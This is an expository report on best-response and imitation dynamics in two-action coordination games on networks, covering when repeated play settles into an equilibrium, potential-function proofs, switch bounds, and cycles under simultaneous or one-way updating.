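# Best-response and imitation updating in two-action coordination games on networks: when play settles

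## The game, the network and the revision rules

In a coordination game, people do better when they choose the same thing as those they deal with. For example, two friends who want to exchange messages need the same application. When the game is played on a network, many people face such a choice at once, but each deals only with certain others, called neighbours. People reconsider their choices from time to time, and each change may prompt neighbours to change theirs. The theory is about where this process leads.

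People can reconsider their choices in more than one way. Hasheminejad and Ramazi (2023), in *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics*, give the example of users choosing between Telegram and WhatsApp. Some go by how many of their friends use each application, which is a case of what game theorists call best response. Others go by how satisfied those friends are, which is a case of imitation.

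### The two-player game

Each of two players chooses A or B, without randomising. Four numbers give a player's payoff:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | R | S |
| **Player plays B** | T | P |

The players have coordination payoffs when R > T and P > S, which means that A gives a higher payoff than B against an A-player, and B gives a higher payoff than A against a B-player. Each inequality compares payoffs within a single column, so the two conditions do not determine whether R is larger than P, or whether a B-player would rather face another B-player or an A-player.

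The payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2 give a stag hunt, which Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, define by the ordering R > T > P > S. In the usual story, A means hunting a stag, which takes two hunters, and B means hunting hare, which one can do alone. Two stag hunters earn 4 each, and either would get 3 by switching to hare. Two hare hunters earn 2 each, and either would get 0 by switching to stag. Neither hunter gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter earns 0 and could earn 2 by switching, while the hare hunter earns 3 and could earn 4, so this outcome is not an equilibrium.

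Hunting stag together is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because R > P. But if a hunter thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare, stag brings (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average and hare brings (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Hare is therefore the risk-dominant action. The general condition is R − T < P − S, here 1 < 2. The two criteria disagree because payoff dominance does not take into account the mismatch payoffs, S and T. If T were 1 instead of 3, stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In a pure coordination game, such as choosing a side of the road to drive on, R = P = 1 and S = T = 0, and neither criterion favours either action.

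A hunter may believe the other will choose stag with any probability q, not just 1/2. The expected payoff is then 4q from stag and 3q + 2(1 − q) from hare, so stag is better when q exceeds 2/3. On a network, stag is better when more than 2/3 of a player's neighbours choose it.

### From two players to a network

Players are the nodes of a network, and each link stands for a game between the two players it joins. A player picks one action and uses it against every neighbour, then adds up the payoffs. Someone with *a* neighbours on A and *b* neighbours on B therefore earns

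u(A) = aR + bS by playing A, and u(B) = aT + bP by playing B.

Some models weight the links, so that a close friend counts for more than an acquaintance, as in *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026). The important restriction is that each player must use the same action with every neighbour, so a player whose neighbours choose different actions cannot match all of them.

Players can have different payoff tables. One user may like WhatsApp for its features and move to Telegram only after many contacts have, while a friend would move after only a few. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, give each player a separate table and do not require the coordination inequalities R > T and P > S. Their networks can therefore contain anti-coordinators, who prefer an action less the more neighbours take it, and stubborn players, for whom one action is best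 whatever the neighbours do. If every table satisfies the inequalities, neither type occurs, and all players want to match their neighbours but differ in how many must take an action before they prefer it too. Economists call this strategic complements, meaning that one player's choice of an action makes it more attractive to others. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) contrasts this with strategic substitutes, where the choice makes the action less attractive.

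When payoffs are summed over neighbours, a player with ten neighbours can easily get a higher total than a player with two, simply by playing more games. This makes a large difference to players who imitate, because they compare total payoffs across the network, but none to players who best-respond, because they compare A and B against a fixed set of neighbours.

### Rules for revising

A myopic adjustment rule is any rule by which players react to the current state without forecasting what others will do next. The two main ones are best response and imitation, and rational imitation combines them. Here uᵢ(X) is what player i would earn by playing X against the neighbours' current actions, and uᵢ is what i earns now.

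**Best response.** The player takes the action that pays most against the neighbours as they stand:

new action of i = whichever of A and B has the larger uᵢ(X).

With coordination payoffs this comes down to counting. A is better when aR + bS > aT + bP, that is, when a(R − T) > b(P − S), and so when

a/(a + b) > (P − S)/(R − T + P − S).

The right-hand side is the player's threshold, the share of neighbours on A above which A is the best response. In the stag hunt above, it is 2/3. A player with five neighbours, three of them on A, would earn 12 from A and 13 from B, and so chooses B. If a fourth neighbour switches to A, the payoffs become 16 and 14, and the player also switches to A.

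**Imitation.** The player copies whoever earns most in the neighbourhood:

new action of i = current action of k, where k has the largest u among i and i's neighbours.

*Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review, calls the rule "unconditional imitation" and "follow the best", and others call it "imitate the best". Papers differ on whether players count themselves among the candidates. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, include the player, so a player who already earns more than every neighbour never switches. Hasheminejad and Ramazi's formula includes only the neighbours, so a player may copy someone who earns less. *Evolutionary games on graphs* sorts looser kinds of imitation by whom the player imitates and with what probability. In proportional imitation, for instance, the player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour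 earns more, copies with a probability that grows with the difference. In this report, imitation without a qualifier means copying the highest earner, oneself included.

**Rational imitation.** The player finds the highest earner k in the same way, but copies only at a gain:

new action of i = xₖ if uᵢ(xₖ) > uᵢ; otherwise i keeps the current action,

where xₖ is the action of k. The formula is a simplified form of the one in Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*. Their verbal description asks only that the player's payoff not fall, but their formula requires it to rise.

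The rules can lead to different choices even with three players. If three players in a row play A, B, A with the stag hunt payoffs, the middle player earns 3 + 3 = 6 and the players at the ends earn nothing. A best-responder in the middle switches to A, which would earn 8. An imitator keeps B because both neighbours earn nothing. A rational imitator also keeps B, even though switching would raise its payoff, because it has no successful A-player to copy. Checking its own payoff therefore protects a rational imitator from harmful copying, but does not lead it to make a useful switch that nobody successful has made.

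The rules also differ in what a player must know. A best-responder needs to know their own payoff table and the neighbours' current actions, but not what anyone else earns. Cao and colleagues also study a version in which players see each neighbour's action only with some probability. An imitator needs no payoff table and need not understand that there is a game, but must see both what the neighbours do and what they earn. A rational imitator needs all of this information. For such reasons, *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (2017) treats proportional imitation as the less demanding rule and the more realistic account of how people and animals decide. Imitation does take less thinking, but whether it takes less information depends on the case, since people often know which application their friends use and have only a vague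 idea of how well it serves them.

An imitator can also react in a single step to a change two links away, because a neighbour's earnings depend on the actions of that neighbour's own neighbours. A best-responder considers only its immediate neighbours' actions.

### Timing, ties and equilibrium

A revision rule determines what a player does when given the chance to revise, and the activation sequence determines who gets that chance and when. Under one-at-a-time updating (called "asynchronous" in the control literature), a single player revises at each step. Under simultaneous updating, all players revise at each step in response to the same previous state. Mixed schemes let some of the players revise at each step.

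Theorists usually assume that the sequence is persistent, meaning that every player gets infinitely many turns. This rules out the trivial case of a player who wants to switch but never gets a turn. The requirement is weak enough to allow both the fixed rotation 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and an order that an opponent has chosen to keep play from settling. Sakhaei and colleagues work mostly with random sequences, in which each player's chance of being picked at each step is always above some fixed positive number, independently of earlier picks. Any finite order of moves then eventually appears with probability one. A guarantee for random sequences is therefore weaker than a guarantee for every persistent sequence.

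In most of these models, a player who finds A and B equally good keeps their current action. Riehl and colleagues also allow players who always choose A in a tie, or who always choose B.

An equilibrium is a state in which no player would switch under their own rule if given the next turn. If everyone follows best response and keeps the current action in a tie, the equilibria are exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria. Under other rules, the two sets may differ. An equilibrium in which all players choose the same action is a consensus, and one in which both actions are played is a split equilibrium. With coordination payoffs, both consensus states are equilibria under all three rules, because a best-responder already matches every neighbour and an imitator has no other action to copy.

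Six players are enough for both actions to persist. Suppose three players are all neighbours of one another and play A, the other three are linked in the same way and play B, and one link joins the two groups. The A-player on that link has two neighbours on A and one on B, which is the threshold share of 2/3, so both actions yield 8. If ties preserve the current action, all six best-responders stay put. If ties go to B, this player switches. B then yields 5 for each of the other two A-players and A yields 4, so they switch too. In the original state, the B-player on the link gets 7 and has an A-neighbour who gets 8. An imitator would copy A and drop to 4, while a rational imitator would keep B. The state is therefore an equilibrium under rational imitation, and under best response when ties preserve the current action, but not under imitation.

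### Where the models come from

The idea of a threshold predates most of this work. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined it as the number or proportion of others who must act before a given person does. In the best-known example, 100 people stand in a square, and their thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter also gave friends twice the influence of strangers and found that who knows whom could overturn the outcome.

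Cao and colleagues note that best response on a network is equivalent to a threshold model of this kind. Two differences matter, though. In Granovetter's simplest version nobody leaves the riot, so the process has to stop, but a player in a network game can go back to B. Thresholds also carry less information than payoffs because, as Granovetter pointed out, they don't measure how good an outcome is for anyone. In the stag hunt, for example, adding 10 to both T and R leaves the threshold at 2/3 but raises the payoff from each interaction with an A-player by 10.

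Imitation came from evolutionary game theory, which began with strategies that spread because successful individuals leave more offspring. In social settings, strategies can spread because people copy successful individuals. According to *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011), Nowak and May studied the imitate-the-best rule by simulation on a two-dimensional grid. Best response and imitation are still associated with different fields: Raducha and San Miguel link best response to economics, and unconditional imitation to complexity research and social science.

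Control engineers began studying both rules because they wanted to steer such networks, for instance by paying people to adopt an action, which requires knowing whether the network settles. Their terminology can mislead, since Sakhaei and colleagues use "coordination payoff matrix" only for games that also have opponent-coordinating payoffs (R at least S, and P at least T). The stag hunt fails this condition because a hare hunter prefers a partner who hunts stag.

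### Three separate questions

In *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016) frame the question of whether play stops as whether people reach decisions that satisfy them. The answer can depend on timing alone. In the earlier example, three best-responders in a row start on A, B, A. If all revise at once, the ends move to B and the middle to A, which gives B, A, B. At the next step they all move back, and the cycle repeats forever. If they revise one at a time, they stop after at most two switches. For larger networks, the usual way to prove that play stops is to find a potential function, a number that every switch moves in the same direction.

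Play can stop before all players choose the same action. This can happen with the six players who have one link between their groups, even though each of them would like to match all neighbours. Whether play stops in agreement depends on the shape of the network and on which players start with each action.

In the row of three, when best-responders move one at a time, the action they settle on depends on who revises first. If the middle player does, all three end on A and earn 4, 8 and 4. If a player at either end does, that player joins the middle player on B, the middle player then prefers to stay there, and all three end on B with half the income. Three imitators end on B in any order, because the only successful player they see is a B-player. In both final states, nobody wants to switch. Economists have given most attention to which action players settle on, above all where payoff dominance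 and risk dominance favor different actions. Weidenholzer's *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) surveys that literature.

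## Best response, one player at a time

Best-responders with coordination payoffs always stop switching eventually if they revise one at a time and every link runs both ways. This holds for any network, even if players have different payoff tables and an opponent chooses the order of turns. The proof uses a potential function in which the players' thresholds and the links between A-players have opposite signs.

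### From payoffs to a threshold

Take a player with *d* neighbours, *a* of them on A. Each neighbour on A adds R − T to the advantage of A over B, and each neighbour on B takes away P − S. Therefore

u(A) − u(B) = a(R − T) − (d − a)(P − S) = K(a − θ),

where K = R − T + P − S and θ = d(P − S)/K.

With coordination payoffs K is positive, so A is the best response when a > θ and B when a < θ. This is the threshold rule with θ as a number of neighbours instead of a share. In the stag hunt K is 3, and a player with five neighbours has θ = 10/3. With three neighbours on A the formula gives 3(3 − 10/3) = −1, which matches the earlier example, where A earned 12 and B earned 13.

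Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025) derive the same expression in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*. They point out that the threshold share is also the probability of A in the mixed equilibrium of the two-player game, where each player randomises to leave the other indifferent. The expression also covers other games. If T > R and S > P, then K is negative and the inequality reverses, so A is best when a is *below* θ, and the player is called an anticoordinator. In a prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), A does worse than B against either kind of neighbour, so B is the best response whatever the neighbours do.

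Only the differences R − T and P − S matter to a best-responder, so Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, give each player a payoff table with a single free number, q. A match on one action gives a payoff of q, a match on the other gives 1 − q, and a mismatch gives 0. They note that most earlier analyses of the threshold model let each player switch only once, as in Granovetter's riot, so play had to stop. If players can return to B, showing that they don't switch back and forth forever requires an argument.

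### A number that every switch lowers

The argument depends on finding a quantity that moves in the same direction at every switch. The number of A-players doesn't work because it can rise and then fall. If three stag hunters in a row start on B, A, B and take turns in the order 1, 2, 1, the number of A-players runs 1, 2, 1, 0. The number of matched links can also fall, as it does when the player with five neighbours switches from A to B and matches two of them instead of three. Total income can fall even when the switching player gains. If the row stands at A, A, B and the middle player moves to B, that player's income rises from 4 to 5, but the three players' total income drops from 11 to 7.

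A combination of thresholds and links does work. Write xᵢ = 1 if player i is on A and xᵢ = 0 if i is on B, and let

Φ = Σ θᵢxᵢ − (number of links joining two A-players).

Each A-player i adds θᵢ to Φ, and each link between two A-players subtracts 1. When player i, who has aᵢ neighbours on A, switches and everyone else stays put, there are two cases.

- If i goes from B to A, Φ gains θᵢ and loses aᵢ, because i now has an A–A link with each of those neighbours. The change is θᵢ − aᵢ. A best-responder makes this move only if aᵢ > θᵢ, so the change is negative.
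- If i goes from A to B, the change is aᵢ − θᵢ. A best-responder makes this move only if aᵢ < θᵢ, so the change is again negative.

Every switch therefore lowers Φ, so play can never return to a state it has left. Since n players have only 2ⁿ states, the switching must end. If the activation sequence is persistent, every player gets another turn after the last switch and keeps their current action, so the final state is an equilibrium.

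The players' thresholds can all differ, because the proof compares each player only with that player's own θᵢ. But it does use the fact that a link between two A-players counts for both of them.

### Four players, three endings

Four players form the path 1–2–3–4, with thresholds θ = (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). Players 1, 2 and 4 want A if at least one neighbour plays it, and player 3 wants A only if both neighbours do. Ordinary payoff tables produce equivalent thresholds. If players 1, 3 and 4 have the stag hunt table and player 2 has the same table with T = 1 in place of 3, the exact thresholds are 2/3, 4/5, 4/3 and 2/3. Moving each threshold to the midpoint between the whole numbers on either side changes nobody's choice, because a player can only have a whole number of A-neighbours.

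The players start on (A, B, B, A). Two charges of 0.5 and no A–A link make Φ equal to 1.

| Order of turns | After the first turn | After the second turn | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 3 | A, A, B, A | A, A, A, A | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, then 4 | B, B, B, A | B, B, B, B | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 2, then 4 | A, A, B, A | A, A, B, B | 1, 0.5, 0 |

In the first row, player 2 joins player 1 on A. Player 3 then has two neighbours on A and switches to it too. In the second row, the players at both ends switch to B before any middle player switches to A. The third row begins like the first, but player 4 switches to B before player 3 moves. Players 2 and 3 then each have one neighbour on A and one on B, which is enough to keep player 2 on A but not enough for player 3 to switch to it. No player wants to switch in any of the three final states.

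If each turn goes to one of the four players at random, play ends in all B with probability 1/2, the split with probability 1/3 and all A with probability 1/6. Players 1, 2 and 4 want to switch at the start, and each is equally likely to switch first. If player 1 switches first, play always ends in all B. If player 2 does, all A and the split are equally likely, and if player 4 does, all B and the split are equally likely.

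Φ does not track the players' total payoff. With the payoff tables above, the total is 24 when everyone plays A, 15 in the split and 12 when everyone plays B, yet Φ is 0 in all three cases. With exact rather than rounded thresholds, Φ would be about 0.47 when everyone plays A and 0 when everyone plays B, so the outcome with the highest total payoff would not have the lowest Φ.

### How many switches

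Because the thresholds can be set halfway between whole numbers, each switch lowers Φ by at least 1/2. It remains to find how far Φ can fall in all. Let m be the number of links, dᵢ the number of i's neighbours (at least one for everybody) and C the number of links that join an A-player to a B-player. Adding up the neighbours of all A-players counts each A–A link twice and each mixed link once, which gives

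2Φ = Σ (2θᵢ − dᵢ)xᵢ + C.

With coordination payoffs the rounded θᵢ lies between 1/2 and dᵢ − 1/2, so 2θᵢ − dᵢ is at most dᵢ − 1 in size. The first sum can therefore vary by no more than Σ(dᵢ − 1) = 2m − n, and C can vary by no more than m. Together 2Φ can fall by at most 3m − n, and each switch uses up at least 1 of this. So there are at most

3m − n switches.

The stag hunters who started on B, A, B reach this limit. They have two links among three players, which allows 3 · 2 − 3 = 3 switches, and the order 1, 2, 1 produces all three. If people have ten neighbours on average, m is 5n and the limit is 14 switches per person, however large the population. The limit applies only to switches, since a player may get many turns without wanting to switch. Under a fixed rotation, a full round with no switch means play has settled, so 3m − n + 1 rounds are always enough.

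The usual time to equilibrium depends on the shape of the network as well as the number of links. In simulations by Xia and colleagues, who pick one player at random at each step, the average time for coordinators increases with the average path length, which is the average number of links on the shortest path between two players, while the average time for anticoordinators decreases.

Φ may also have many low points at which play can stop. Xia and colleagues analyse a chain of hubs in which each hub has its own leaves, neighbours with no other link. If each inner hub has at least two leaves and the threshold share is not too close to 0 or 1, a hub's leaves can keep it on its action even if the hubs on both sides play the other one. Each hub can then play either action, so a chain of h hubs has 2ʰ equilibria. Without the inner hubs' leaves, the chain is a plain path, and only all A and all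 B remain (unless the threshold share is exactly one half). The four-player path has a third equilibrium only because players 2 and 3 have different thresholds. Adam and colleagues found that, depending on the thresholds alone, the number of equilibria on a ring can be as low as 2 or at least as high as 2 to the power n/3. Counting equilibria on a general network is #P-complete, so no fast method is known.

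### Ties, stubborn players and weighted links

The proof so far assumes that a player with a tie keeps the current action. A player who always picks A in a tie behaves like one whose threshold is half a neighbour lower, and a player who always picks B behaves like one whose threshold is half a neighbour higher, so play still settles under either rule. It may never settle if players break ties by tossing a coin. Suppose every player has a threshold share of one half, and one player has two neighbours, one from a group of three mutual friends on A and the other from a similar group on B. The members of the two groups never change their actions, because most of each member's neighbours play the same action as that member. The player in between has a tie at every turn and goes on changing forever.

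Setting θᵢ = −1/2 or θᵢ = dᵢ + 1/2 makes player i stubborn, meaning that i prefers the same action whatever the neighbors do. Each stubborn player switches at most once and raises the upper bound on the total number of switches by 2. If each action has at least one stubborn player, consensus is no longer possible.

The argument also works for weighted links, provided each link has the same weight for both players. Φ then subtracts the total weight of the A–A links instead of their number, and it still falls at every switch. With arbitrary weights it may fall by very little, so the limit of 3m − n no longer applies, but play still stops because the number of states is finite.

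### Exact potentials and unequal tables

Monderer and Shapley (1996) studied exact potential games, in which a single function for all players changes by exactly the amount a player gains or loses whenever that player switches alone. Coordination games on networks come close to this. A player who moves from B to A gains K(a − θ), and −Φ changes by a − θ. If K is the same for all players, −KΦ is an exact potential, even if their thresholds differ.

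Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2019), in *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*, note that this result is well known for equal thresholds but also holds for unequal ones. Their payoff formula gives every player the same K and captures the differences between players in a separate term for each player's own preference between the two actions. Adam and colleagues use payoff tables with K = 1 throughout. Both papers therefore fix the scale of the payoffs in advance, and the result can fail for payoff tables without this restriction.

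In the four-player path, K is 5 for player 2 and 3 for the others. Suppose a stag hunter and a player with player 2's table are joined by one link and both start on B. The stag hunter moves to A and loses 2, the other player moves to A and gains 3, the stag hunter returns to B and loses 1, and the other player returns to B and gains 2. Both are back where they started, but the gains and losses add up to +2. An exact potential changes by the moving player's gain or loss at each step, so it would need two different values for the same pair of actions, which is impossible. Dividing each player's gains and losses by that player's K removes the contradiction, because the sum becomes −2/3 + 3/5 − 1/3 + 2/5 = 0. A function that matches players' gains after such a rescaling is a *weighted* potential.

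A weighted potential proves that play stops just as well as an exact one does, because a best-responder acts on the sign of a gain and not on its size. The difference matters in models where players make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose them more payoff. A potential alone doesn't guarantee that play stops soon. Monderer and Shapley's general result is that play ends after a finite number of steps, which could be very large. The limit above comes from counting links.

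### Anticoordinators settle too

Ramazi and colleagues proved in 2016 that a network made up entirely of coordinators, or entirely of anticoordinators, almost surely reaches an equilibrium, whatever its shape and distribution of thresholds. Their theorem covers both one-at-a-time and partly simultaneous updating. They thought the result for anticoordinators was perhaps the more surprising. Each move towards A gives an anticoordinator's neighbours a reason to leave A, so one might expect play never to settle.

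Anticoordinators who update one at a time also stop switching eventually. Each moves to A when a < θ and to B when a > θ, the reverse of what a coordinator does, so every switch raises Φ. Because there are finitely many states, Φ cannot rise forever. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bounds how long this takes. Its potential adds up one threshold term per player and one point for every link whose two ends match, which in the notation used here is −2Φ plus a constant. This potential lies between 0 and 3m and falls by at least 1 at each switch, so the players reach an equilibrium within 3m rounds of a fixed order. Anticoordinators have no obvious equilibria like the two consensus states, so running the process is a practical way to find one.

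The guarantee depends on players looking only at others. Qiu and colleagues compare this case with one in which players also count their own action, as a driver choosing a lane might count their own car as traffic. One-at-a-time play can then run through cycles whose length grows exponentially with the number of players, and deciding whether an equilibrium exists becomes NP-complete. Sakhaei and colleagues give a three-person example in which everyone adopts whichever of two colours fewer people have, themselves included. With two people on red and one on blue, a red player moves to blue. Red is now the rarer colour, so a blue player moves to red, and the switching never stops. If they counted only each other, the red players would see one of each colour and stay. Coordinators who count themselves become slower to switch, but they still settle.

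Ramazi and colleagues concluded that an irregular network and a varied population are not enough to make threshold players cycle. Cycling also requires some other factor, such as imitation or a mix of coordinators and anticoordinators. One-way links are another such factor.

### One-way links

Suppose three players stand in a ring and each cares only about the next: player 1 about player 2, player 2 about player 3, and player 3 about player 1. With coordination payoffs the best response is to copy that one person. Sakhaei and colleagues start such a ring on (A, B, A) and give the players turns in the order 1, 2, 3, over and over. The states are

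(A, B, A), (B, B, A), (B, A, A), (B, A, B), (A, A, B), (A, B, B), (A, B, A).

After six steps the ring is back where it began. A player switches at every step, and play passes through every state except the two where it would have stopped.

In this ring Φ both rises and falls. At the start players 1 and 3 are on A and have a link, so Φ = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Player 1 then moves to B to match player 2, which removes one charge of 0.5 but also breaks the match with player 3, so Φ rises to 0.5. Player 1 ignores the match with player 3 because only player 3 gains from it. On a two-way link, a player who breaks a match also loses by it and takes that loss into account. No other function could fall at every switch either, because the ring returns to its first state.

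The cycle depends on the order of turns. Whenever the three players disagree, one of them is alone on an action, and play reaches consensus if that player moves next. If each player is equally likely to move next, each turn has a one-in-three chance of producing consensus, so reaching it takes three turns on average. Sakhaei and colleagues prove that random turns lead to an equilibrium with probability one under any monotone rule, meaning one where more A-players never turn a choice of A into B, and likewise for B. So with one-way links, coordinators are no longer guaranteed to settle under every persistent order, but they still settle with probability one under random orders. *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021) examines this kind of network in general and uses the structure of the links to describe the equilibria and where one-at-a-time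 best response leads.

With anticoordinators, an equilibrium may not even exist. If each of the three players in the ring wants to differ from the next, they cannot all succeed with only two actions, so play never settles, whatever order they update in.

### Coordinators among anticoordinators

Even with a two-way link, play between two players never settles if one wants to match and the other wants to differ. Suppose player 1 is a coordinator, player 2 is an anticoordinator, and both start on A. Player 2 moves to B, player 1 follows to B, player 2 goes back to A, and player 1 follows again. Vanelli and colleagues use this game, known as matching pennies, as the simplest case without an equilibrium in pure strategies. Updating in a random order does not make play settle either, because in each of the four states one player wants to switch.

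The two halves of the earlier proof can't be combined here, because a coordinator's switches lower Φ and an anticoordinator's raise it. Vanelli and colleagues prove that when everyone interacts with everyone, a game with even one player of each type has no exact potential. Each group would still settle if the other group's actions were fixed. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) shows that fixing the anticoordinators' actions leaves an ordinary coordination game among the coordinators, with thresholds shifted by those actions. When play never settles, it is because each group keeps changing the other's thresholds.

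Play can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose the pair is joined by a third player, a coordinator whose only neighbour is player 1, and player 1 now wants A as soon as either neighbour has it. Then player 1 on A, player 2 on B and player 3 on A is an equilibrium. But suppose everyone starts on B and turns repeat in the order 2, 1, 2, 1, 3. Player 2 moves to A, player 1 follows, and player 2 returns to B. Player 1 then returns to B too, because neither neighbour is on A. Player 3 moves last, when player 1 is on B, and so stays on B. Everyone is back where they started, so the cycle never ends, even though the order is persistent. Under random turns, player 3 will sooner or later move while player 1 is on A. Players 1 and 3 then stay on A because each has the other as a neighbour on A, and player 2 settles on B.

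*Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) generalises what the third player does in this example. The game has an equilibrium if the coordinators form a cohesive set, with enough links among themselves to stay on a common action whatever the anticoordinators choose. If all the coordinators start on the same action, none of them will switch. With the coordinators fixed, the game among the anticoordinators has a potential, so they adjust until none of them wants to switch.

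An equilibrium is easier to guarantee in very large populations where everyone interacts with everyone. Vanelli and colleagues consider a continuous population with smoothly spread thresholds. If a share z of people play A, the share who would want A in response varies continuously with z and stays between 0 and 1. The two shares must therefore be equal at some z, which is an equilibrium. In a finite population of n players, the response moves in jumps and can skip over the point where the shares would be equal, as it does in matching pennies. Checking the n + 1 possible numbers of A-players is enough to tell whether this happens. Neither result shows whether players who revise step by step would reach the equilibrium.

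When no equilibrium exists, the share of time that play spends in each state can still settle in the long run. If the two players in matching pennies get turns at random with equal chances, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four states. Cao and colleagues study networks of coordinators, anticoordinators and stubborn players who see each neighbour's action only with some probability. They prove that one-at-a-time best response reaches an equilibrium if there is one and otherwise approaches a stationary distribution, in which the chance of finding the network in any given state no longer changes. To show that play reaches an existing equilibrium, they use a sequence of turns that starts next to a stubborn player and works outwards, in which each coordinator happens to see only the neighbour who has just moved. Such a sequence is unlikely, but its probability is above zero, so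 it occurs given unlimited time.

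## Best response when several players move at once

Two linked players who want to match can stay mismatched forever if they always revise at the same moment. Suppose one is on A and the other is on B. Each switches to the action the other is leaving, so (A, B) becomes (B, A), and the next step returns them to (A, B). If only one of them had moved, they would have matched. The potential function Φ from one-at-a-time play doesn't rule out this cycle, because Φ is certain to fall only when a player switches while their neighbours keep their actions.

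On any network with two-way links, coordinators who all revise at every step end either in an equilibrium or in a cycle of two states. In such a cycle, each player either keeps the same action or switches at every step. Goles and Olivos found the argument in 1980 while studying cellular automata, which are networks of simple units that all update together by a fixed rule. Kaaser, Mallmann-Trenn and Natale (2015), in *On the Voting Time of the Deterministic Majority Process*, also credit Poljak and Sůra, who reached it independently in 1983. Computer scientists call the case where everyone follows the majority of their neighbours the "Democrats and Republicans" puzzle.

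### An energy over two successive states

Let xᵢ(t) be 1 if player i is on A at step t and 0 if i is on B, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The proof uses the energy

E(t) = −Σ aᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) xⱼ(t−1) + Σ θᵢ (xᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t−1)).

The first sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each link once in each direction. Each term compares a player's current action with a neighbour's action one step earlier.

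Both E(t) and E(t+1) contain the state at step t. They differ only in that E(t+1) has the state at t+1 where E(t) has the state at t−1. Links run both ways, so aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, and the difference simplifies to

E(t+1) − E(t) = −Σ [xᵢ(t+1) − xᵢ(t−1)] · [aᵢ(t) − θᵢ],

where aᵢ(t) is the number of i's neighbours on A at step t. A player who takes the same action at t+1 as at t−1 adds nothing to this sum. Suppose instead that i was on B at t−1 and is on A at t+1. The first bracket is then 1, and the second is positive because i chose A in response to the state at step t. The player therefore lowers E. If i was on A and is now on B, both brackets are negative, and E again falls.

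So E falls at every step until all players are back on the action they had two steps before. That must happen eventually, because there are only finitely many pairs of states. Play then repeats every two steps, because the same states produce the same responses. If the two states are identical, play has reached an equilibrium.

In the four-player path from the previous section, with thresholds (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5), one-at-a-time play from (A, B, B, A) could end in three states, all equilibria. If everyone moves at once, play goes to (B, A, B, B), then (A, B, B, B), then back to (B, A, B, B), and players 1 and 2 keep swapping actions forever. The energy E is 0.5 after the first step and 0 from then on. It drops because player 4 plays A at the start and B two steps later.

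A player who always picks the same action in a tie just has a slightly different threshold, but one who keeps their current action in a tie responds partly to that action. If θᵢ is a whole number, this second player behaves as if they had a self-link of weight 1/2 and a threshold 1/4 higher. The proof still works with self-links because it uses only the symmetry aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. Adam and colleagues prove the two-step limit for self-links and for links of any weight, positive or negative, provided each link has the same weight at both ends. The limit therefore also holds for anticoordinators. For example, two linked anticoordinators who both start on A switch together to B, then back to A.

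Without symmetry, cycles can be longer. A coordinator and an anticoordinator linked to each other still cycle through all four states, as they do when they take turns. In a one-way ring of three players who each copy the next, a single A travels round the ring in three steps. Separate one-way rings of 2, 3, 5 and 7 players, each with a single A, have 17 players in total but take 210 steps to return to their joint starting state.

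### Two histories that never meet

Two-cycles are easiest to understand on a bipartite network, where players divide into two sides with links only between the sides. The four-player path is an example, with players 1 and 3 on one side and players 2 and 4 on the other. When everyone moves at once, the actions of players 1 and 3 at step 2 depend only on the actions of players 2 and 4 at step 1, which depend only on the actions of players 1 and 3 at step 0. The starting actions of players 2 and 4 begin a separate chain of responses that never affects the first.

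In each chain the sides take turns, so no two linked players move together, and the chain settles on an equilibrium. If both chains settle on the same equilibrium, so does the network. If they settle on different equilibria, the network alternates between two states, each combining one side's actions from one equilibrium with the other side's actions from the other. Adam and colleagues show that every two-cycle on a bipartite network arises in this way, so a network with F equilibria has exactly F(F − 1)/2 two-cycles. The path has three equilibria and therefore three two-cycles. Of its 16 starting states, 5 lead to an equilibrium and 11 to a two-cycle.

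The same approach works for networks that are not bipartite once they are doubled. Doubling gives each player a copy and replaces each link between i and j with two links, one from i to the copy of j and one from j to the copy of i. If the originals hold the state at step t and the copies hold the state at step t−1, E(t) is Φ for the doubled network. Adam and colleagues use this doubling in their proof, along with a second construction that turns every threshold into a majority rule. They attach small groups of players who never change action, some on A and some on B, until each player's threshold is exactly half of the enlarged neighbourhood. Each switch then reduces the number of links between players using different actions.

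A two-cycle also requires each alternating player to have more alternating neighbours who are out of step with them than in step. This is because the player must see more neighbours on A just before choosing A than just before choosing B. If all players are neighbours of one another, this is possible only if equally many alternate in each phase.

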